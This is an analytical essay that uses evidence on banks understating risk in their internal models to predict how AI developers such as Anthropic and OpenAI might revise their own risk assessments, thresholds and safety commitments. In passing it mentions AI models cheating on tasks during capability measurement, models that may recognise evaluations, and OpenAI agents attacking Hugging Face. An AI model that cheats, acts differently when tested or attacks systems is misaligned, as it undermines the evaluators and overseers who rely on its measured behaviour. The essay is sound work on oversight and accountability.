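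Banks' average probability-of-default estimates (PDs) were about 1.5 times the default rates, but the ratio varied widely between banks. At the median bank, PDs were 1.7 times the default rate, while at the tenth percentile they were only half of it. Because caution at one bank does not protect the creditors of another, Casellina and colleagues tested each grade separately.

In a grade with 1,000 borrowers and a probability of default (PD) of 1%, the bank should expect ten defaults a year. If borrowers default independently of one another, the chance of 16 or more defaults is less than 5%, so the standard test would reject the PD if that many occurred. By this test, 16.7% of the loans by value were in grades whose PDs were too low.

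But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession affects many of them at once. If the correlation between them is 12%, which is at the low end of the range in the Basel Committee's formula for large companies, 31 or more defaults should occur in one year out of twenty even if the PD is correct. Default rates also tend to stay high or low for several years, so successive years provide less independent evidence. After adjusting for both effects, Casellina and colleagues found that only about 3% of the loans were in grades whose PDs were too low. Correcting these PDs would reduce the banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio by about 0.04 percentage points, or 0.10 under the standard test.

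Beyer and Kund cite this study as evidence that a sizeable share of models does not understate risk. The study makes it unlikely that most European banks now report PDs far below the true level for these loans. However, a test that allows for correlation also lets more bad estimates pass. If the true PD in the example were 2%, the bank should expect 20 defaults, well below 31. The 3% is therefore the share of loans for which the data can show understatement, and the true share could be higher.

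The period was also favourable to the banks, because PDs should reflect a long-run average that includes recessions and so should exceed default rates in years when few companies fail. The EBA found that average PDs also exceeded average default rates over ten years, which is a fairer comparison, but those ten years did not include the financial crisis. Default rates on most household loans have risen since 2022, and in some portfolios PDs have risen less than default rates. The EBA warns that banks may be losing some of their safety margin in those portfolios.

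These results are more reassuring than those for German loans between 2008 and 2012, which every year defaulted more often than banks had predicted. The newer data cover a different class of borrowers and mostly date from after the ECB's inspections began. Casellina and colleagues observe that the share of loans with PDs that are too low has been falling, and think the likely causes are better data and larger safety margins. If so, banks' estimates improved once supervisors examined them closely, whatever had made them too low before.

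### From a shortfall to a motive

Reuters reported that the ECB's review found banks had underreported their risk. This is a broadly fair description of the figures for the inspected models, although part of the increase reflects caution or banks' own model changes. Readers may also take it to mean that the banks knew they were underreporting, which the inspections didn't establish.

The ECB blamed some of the deficiencies on the rules and on supervisors. Before 2014, national authorities had interpreted the same requirements differently or had given banks no guidance. For example, authorities in only a minority of countries had told banks explicitly which years to include in their average default rates. A bank that followed its national supervisor's instructions could therefore receive a finding from the ECB. Inspectors also based some findings on draft standards that were not yet binding.

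National differences in how supervisors interpret the rules can explain why results differ between countries, but they aren't evidence that a bank didn't change its models to lower reported risk. If a national supervisor was deliberately lenient, as in Colliard's later theory, its interpretation helped lower reported risk, and the bank benefited without making any choice of its own.

The direction of the corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a limitation can only add to RWA. The hypothetical bank described earlier has models that are 10% too high for half of its 100 portfolios and 10% too low for the rest. If an inspector corrects only the understatements, RWA rises from €100 billion to €105 billion, even though the bank's errors had no bias.

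To produce a 12% increase in this way, the errors would have to be about 24% in each direction, so the models would be very inaccurate even if they were unbiased. The EBA's survey of supervisors, which also counted estimates that were too high, suggests that errors that lowered capital requirements were more common than errors that raised them. The survey can't show whether banks chose those errors or only failed to look for them.

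Inspectors are also likely to miss strategic changes that break no rule. The ECB tended to order banks to change their calculations where the rules prescribed them, but it more often asked banks to analyse, justify or document their choices where the rules let them design their own approach. A bank that had built three defensible models and submitted the one with the lowest PDs might therefore have been asked for better documentation, with no effect on its RWA. So the €275 billion could include many honest mistakes and leave out much of the strategic behaviour.

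Same-borrower studies are better evidence of motive than inspections because they compare banks with different incentives. Inspections give a better measure of how much capital was missing. Neither shows directly why a bank changed a particular model.

### Fewer models and a floor under the rest

Regulators have responded by fixing models, banning some of them, and limiting how far the rest can lower capital requirements. The EBA's programme of common definitions and methods is meant to fix models. Banks were supposed to complete most of the resulting changes by January 2022, but some will not finish until 2026, partly because supervisors have to inspect and approve each material change.

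The final Basel III package of 2017 removed models where data are scarcest. Banks may no longer use their own models for operational risk. For loans to large companies and financial institutions, they may estimate the probability of default (PD) but must take the loss given default (LGD) from the rules, an approach called foundation IRB. The ECB had to impose floors on many of banks' LGD estimates for these loans. In the EU, where the new rules for loans took effect in January 2025, the volume of loans under foundation IRB has since risen sharply. But the package also lowered the minimum LGD for home loans from 10% to 5%.

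The output floor prevents a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach. A bank with standardised RWA of €400 billion, for example, has a floor of €290 billion. If its models give €260 billion, it must use €290 billion. A new model that lowers modelled RWA by another €20 billion would not change its capital requirement, so the bank has no capital reason to prefer that model.

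If the models give €330 billion, the same change lowers RWA by the full €20 billion, and the floor does not discourage it. A bank whose true RWA are €350 billion can report €300 billion and stay above the floor. The floor therefore limits the total reduction but does not ensure that the estimates are accurate, and it may require too much capital from a bank whose loans are safe. Because the floor applies to total RWA, a bank can also offset very low risk weights on home loans with higher ones on company loans.

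The EU is introducing the floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 to the full 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom plans to apply its version of the reforms from January 2027. Large American banks must already calculate their capital requirement for loans under both approaches and meet the higher one, so their own credit models can't reduce it below the standardised figure. In 2023, US regulators proposed to stop banks from using these models to calculate capital requirements. After strong opposition from banks, they issued a new proposal in March 2026.

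The European floor still depends partly on the estimates it is meant to limit. The standardised approach normally gives a company without a public credit rating a risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% when they calculate the floor, provided that their own PD for the company is no higher than 0.5%. For €1 billion of such loans, this lowers the contribution to the full floor from €725 million to €471 million. A bank that revises its PD for these companies from 0.6% to 0.5% can therefore lower both its modelled RWA and its floor.

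## What the bank record predicts for AI developers who revise their own risk assessments

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also assess how dangerous those systems are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, each publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches a set threshold for them. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides whether its model has reached the threshold. A bank with an approved risk model has some of the same freedom, but it can't rewrite the minimum capital ratio the way an AI developer can rewrite its own framework.

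### Where the comparison holds

A bank has an incentive to understate risk when it knows more about its assets than the supervisor does, can choose how to measure them, saves money by reporting a lower figure, and faces only a small penalty if caught. AI developers meet all of these conditions to some degree.

The gap in knowledge between AI developers and outsiders is wide. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown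 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. Bank supervisors also keep files confidential, but they have a legal right to see them, whereas METR needed an invitation.

Developers also choose their tests without anyone's approval, and crossing a threshold can be expensive because a developer may then have to improve its security, restrict access to a model, or delay it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* mentions that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so at least some safety measures have a commercial cost.

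Fines for misstating risk are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers that took effect in January 2026, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. A developer can also lose staff, customers and the trust of governments, and investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. These losses may well exceed the fine, but, as with banks, they occur only if somebody discovers the misstatement.

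### Where it breaks down

Economists could calculate how much capital a bank saved by understating its risk, because every estimate fed into a capital requirement. AI risk assessments usually conclude with a verbal rating instead of a number. If a developer changes a rating from "low" to "very low", nobody can calculate how much the developer saved, or even how large the change was.

There are also few AI developers, so a similar study of them would have less data. Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 observations of loans under banks' own models, and Sizova had 252 model revisions from 17 banks. Anthropic's current policy provides for a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the commentator thezvi. If five developers did the same for three years, they would produce 30 to 60 reports. That might be enough to reveal a large bias but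 probably not a small one.

Researchers can compare banks' estimates of default risk with outcomes because some loans default every year, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to compare with their estimates. The nearest equivalent in banking is the one-in-a-thousand loss behind the Basel formula, and nobody can test estimates of that either. Less serious AI incidents happen, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but a developer's record on these may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

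When a bank introduces a new risk model, its loans stay the same, so the change in risk weights comes from the model. Changes in an AI developer's risk assessments are harder to attribute, because a new version of Claude may have new capabilities and Anthropic may test it with new methods at the same time. An AI model can also react to being tested, which a loan cannot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

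AI developers also have different motives from banks. Prescott could assume that no bank gains by claiming to be riskier than it is. An AI developer sometimes can, because many dangerous capabilities are also selling points. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and that the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails. Investors may therefore welcome news that Anthropic is close to a safety threshold for automated research. This makes a high capability rating weaker evidence of candour than a bank's admission that its loans are risky. A developer gains no such advantage from reporting that its model pursues unintended aims or that its safeguards failed.

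### Changing the promise and changing the measurement

A bank that is short of capital can close the gap by adopting a risk model that gives lower risk-weighted assets. Lowering the minimum capital ratio would also close it, but only the regulator can do that. An AI developer can change either its risk measurement or its commitments. A new measurement changes the reported risk of a given AI model, whereas a new commitment changes how the company responds to the same reported risk.

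Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the original policy implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new version, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

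*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet, and many outsiders regard it as a broken promise. Anthropic changed a commitment without making any model look safer, and it announced the change and gave its reasons. The bank studies found lower reported figures under unchanged rules, which are harder to see, so version 3.0 is not an example of what they found.

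Some changes to commitments attract less notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force contained general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company's main list of changes didn't mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page did.

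A change to the definition of a threshold falls between the two kinds. A new definition can change whether a model crosses the threshold even if every test result stays the same, much as a bank could lower its reported default rate by narrowing what counts as a default. Anthropic disclosed that it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Someone would have to apply the old and new definitions to the same evidence to learn whether the updates made the thresholds easier or harder to cross.

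If AI developers respond to incentives as banks do, those that weaken the consequences of crossing a risk threshold should have less reason to adjust their measurements to stay just below it. Anthropic may therefore have measured risk more honestly after dropping its pledge to pause, although the results then had less effect on what it was committed to do.

### Ratings that rose

Several risk ratings rose in 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model might act on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It made the same change for misalignment in high-stakes settings in its August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework,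 for cyber capabilities.

These increases rule out the simplest version of the gaming hypothesis, in which a developer never admits to more risk. They are weak evidence about whether the new ratings are high enough. A bank's default estimates also rise when its borrowers get into trouble, yet they can be too low throughout. Opus 5.5 was a new model, so its higher rating may reflect the model, the assessment method or both. OpenAI's announcement was partly against its own interest, since the company restricted access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, but it also advertised those capabilities to customers.

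A correction to an old rating is more informative because the models under assessment stay the same. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its assessment of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company volunteered information that made its record look worse. But its earlier assessments had been too favourable for most of a year, and nobody had noticed. Customers would have complained within days about an error that blocked harmless requests.

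METR found a smaller error in the same direction. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section and objected to the survey's small sample and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the rating because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not automate research in important fields, but it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A correct conclusion with inadequate support is hard to classify as gaming or error, and bank inspectors often had the same problem when a bank could not justify an estimate that might have been right.

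### A threshold at a factor of two

The best-documented case concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for this partly because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before the next. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years of ordinary progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

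In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. At that rate, a year brings 23.6 months of ordinary progress, about eleven days short of the twofold threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

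Other estimates followed, including two in the table from system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes with new models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares these with METR's later result.

| Estimate | Pace relative to ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | below 2 |
| The same report's private figures, as METR calculated | 1.97 |
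| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku | about 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | about 1.9 |

These figures don't all use the same data or method, so they don't show a trend. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent models that Anthropic had not released. A company that counts only its public models would report slower progress than one that counts everything it has built, and both could describe their methods truthfully. Banks had similar discretion over which years to include in an average default rate.

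METR's 95% interval also covers both sides of the threshold, running from 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

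Anthropic changed its position within days, as Zinner showed by comparing three versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model did not meet it. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole.

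The public August report could support a suspicion of gaming, because it placed Anthropic safely below the threshold when the company's own figures were within 2% of it, and METR thought the report understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic had given METR the figures that exposed this, and less than three months later it declared the threshold met on evidence that was still uncertain. A bank that wanted to hide a shortfall would be unlikely to invite an outsider to recalculate it.

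The declaration is weaker evidence of honesty than it would have been under the old policy. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold leads to plans for closer monitoring, better security and more testing, but doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Investors may also have liked the news, and securities law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

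### How far method alone can move a figure

METR's measurements illustrate how much an honest choice of method can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, Behn and colleagues found that German banks' default estimates were typically 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them.

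If a framework set a threshold at 24 hours, a developer could place this model above or below it by choosing how to score cheating, and either rule would sound reasonable. It could count cheating as failure because a model that cheats has not shown it can do the task, or as success because cheating takes skill and a safety test should count what the model is able to achieve. Counting cheating as success would probably be more cautious here, but a developer that sells the model as a capable worker might also prefer that rule.

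METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for a model could thus have dropped from ten hours to eight even though the model had not changed. METR disclosed the correction, so readers could tell it apart from a real change in capability. Readers of a developer's risk rating would need the same information to know whether a lower rating meant a safer model.

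A developer can also choose which quantity to report. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the pace of progress had only about doubled. Cotra explains how both figures can be roughly right.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and the growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of improvement in algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

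speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)²

Her range of two to three times for algorithms therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use them up, which leads her to a rough estimate of ten times. The assumptions are simple and the employees' answers came partly from informal polls, so the agreement between ten and 12 may be luck. But a developer could cite 12 to impress investors or 1.9 to reassure regulators. Anthropic's policy guards against this confusion by specifying the pace of progress and stating that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing.

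### Predictions that evidence could refute

The most direct prediction from banking is that revisions which lower reported risk will cluster when a model is close to a threshold. A developer gains nothing from a lower score if its model is far below the threshold, and no plausible change of method would bring a model far above it back under. Researchers could test this by listing the changes of method made when a model was close to a threshold and calculating how each one affected the reported risk of that same model. If there were ten such changes, each equally likely to raise or lower reported risk, the chance that nine or more would lower it is about 1%. The chance that eight or more would is over 5%, so eight would not be convincing evidence. The prediction would fail if changes near thresholds raised reported risk about as often as they lowered it, or if the imbalance were just as large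 for models nowhere near a threshold.

Even a clear cluster could have an innocent cause, because developers examine their tests most carefully when the result matters. But careful examination should uncover errors in both directions. A developer that fixed only the errors that made its model look dangerous would resemble the hypothetical bank that corrected its 50 overstatements and left the other 50 errors alone.

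With that kind of selective repair, errors that understate risk should last longer than errors that overstate it. The eleven-month classifier gap fits this, but it is a single case. To test this, researchers would need to know when each error began, when the company found it, and what effect it had. If both kinds lasted equally long, developers would be checking more even-handedly than theory suggests.

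If developers behave as the banks did, they will also understate risk more when crossing a threshold becomes more expensive. A change in the law may provide a good test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully improving themselves. If a legal speed limit used developers' own estimates of their rate of progress, high estimates would start to cost them money, as high default estimates did for German banks after 2007. Developers' estimates should then fall relative to independent estimates for the same company and period. If the difference stayed where it was before the law, the prediction would be wrong.

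By the same reasoning, a developer able to redefine a threshold can be expected to make it harder to reach as its models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research a few months before declaring it met, so the timing fits. But a company also has good reason to clarify a vague definition when it is about to matter, and Anthropic still declared the revised threshold met. The prediction would be wrong if, over many revisions, new definitions made thresholds easier to reach as often as harder.

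German banks understated risk less for borrowers with a public rating, which outsiders could check. If AI developers behave similarly, they will understate risk most for internal models, safeguards and misalignment, which are harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can test some capabilities of a released model, and the developer may also want to advertise those capabilities. If independent evaluators had to correct claims about public capabilities as often and by as much as claims about internal safeguards, neither secrecy nor marketing would be affecting developers' claims as expected.

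Weakly capitalised banks understated risk more, which is the hardest bank finding to apply to AI developers. A developer that has fallen behind a rival or needs to raise money may be under similar pressure to release a model quickly. If so, favourable revisions should follow rivals' releases and precede funding rounds. Anthropic's prospectuses are a small piece of evidence against this, since the company admitted more about acceleration in each version as the sale of shares approached. A stock market listing may be an unusual case, because the company is penalised for omissions as well as rewarded for signs of rapid progress.

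### What each detection method would need

No single bank study could separate strategic underreporting of risk from honest error, and the methods that came closest depended on detailed data. The table shows what each method would require for AI.

| Evidence used on banks | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Losses under old and new models for the same scenario | Results of old and new tests on the same AI model |
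| Several banks' estimates for one borrower | Several evaluators' results for one AI model |
| Trading losses compared with reported value-at-risk | Incidents compared with the assessment in force at the time |
| Disclosed model revisions | A dated log of changes to tests, definitions and ratings |
| On-site inspections | Inspectors with access to staff, data and drafts |
| Interest rates as a sign of what the bank believed | Internal forecasts and decisions about security |

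The best way to separate a change in measurement from a change in risk is to run the old and new tests on the same model. Developers who kept their older models and test procedures could easily run both procedures on the last model before the change and the first one after it. Unlike Niepmann and Stebunovs, they would not have to reconstruct the old method from published results. The main obstacle is that old tests become too easy. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, so running an old one might show only that both models pass.

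Evaluators' results are comparable only if they have equal access to the models. If METR sees internal models and another group sees only the public version, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to incentives. The comparison also needs at least one evaluator that gains nothing from a favourable result. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the companies give it access to their models. An evaluator that depends on future invitations may hesitate to publish harsh findings. METR did say that Anthropic may already have crossed a threshold, which is some evidence that this concern did not stop it.

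Drafts of AI risk reports are useful because an outsider who has both the draft and the later version can see which claims remained after questioning, as Kok could with banks' first stress-test submissions. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix (METR, 2026).

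Incidents can test a risk assessment only if the assessment implies that some outcomes are unlikely. Suppose five developers each put the chance of a serious incident at 1% a year. The expected total over four years would be 0.2 incidents. If the estimates were right and the incidents independent, the chance of two or more would be less than 2%, so two incidents would be a good reason to doubt the estimates. If the developers had written only "very low", they could still call the risk very low after two incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their ratings testable by attaching a range of probabilities, even a wide one, to each word they use.

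Logs of revisions already exist for some commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of former safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match everything its bug bounty participants had found. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This is more than most banks published about their models in 2012, but it is a log of goals, and the company judged for itself whether it had met them. A log of measurements would have to give the effect of each change separately, not only the net figure that banks publish each quarter.

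A developer's actions may reveal more than its risk rating, as German banks' interest rates did. For example, an AI company might rate a model's risk as very low but not let its own staff run it without supervision. This would be weaker evidence than an interest rate, because the supervision could also be a sensible precaution against an unlikely disaster. Internal forecasts would be better evidence. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss, although Anthropic based its November declaration partly on what it expected from such models.

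### What laws and commitments supply

Existing laws provide mostly logs and incident reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, the new version with a justification. Developers must therefore disclose a change like version 3.0, but they don't have to test one model under both the old method and the new. When they release new models, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state can compare those reports with earlier assessments, but the public will get only anonymised annual summaries.

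The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in some respects. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models, and when they update a report they include a log of what changed and why. They also normally have to use independent external evaluators. The AI Office could in principle compare developers' results for similar risks, as the European Banking Authority does with banks' estimates. Outside researchers could not repeat the comparison, because most of the material stays confidential.

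Embedded evaluators would be the closest equivalent to the European Central Bank's inspectors. Amodei says they have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic has begun working with some. McCandlish considers METR's assessment separate from this arrangement but a good example of its value. An evaluator working inside the company could see a team pick the most convenient of three tests. Bank inspectors usually arrived after the choice had been made and found only a model that looked sound but was thinly documented.

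An embedded evaluator can't order a correction, whereas the European Central Bank could raise a bank's estimate on its own authority. When METR doubted Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold, it could only publish its disagreement, after Anthropic had decided which evidence to redact. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Amodei's proposed legislation would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Unless it also lets someone other than the developer correct a rating, a developer could still keep a favourable rating after its evaluators had told it the rating was wrong.
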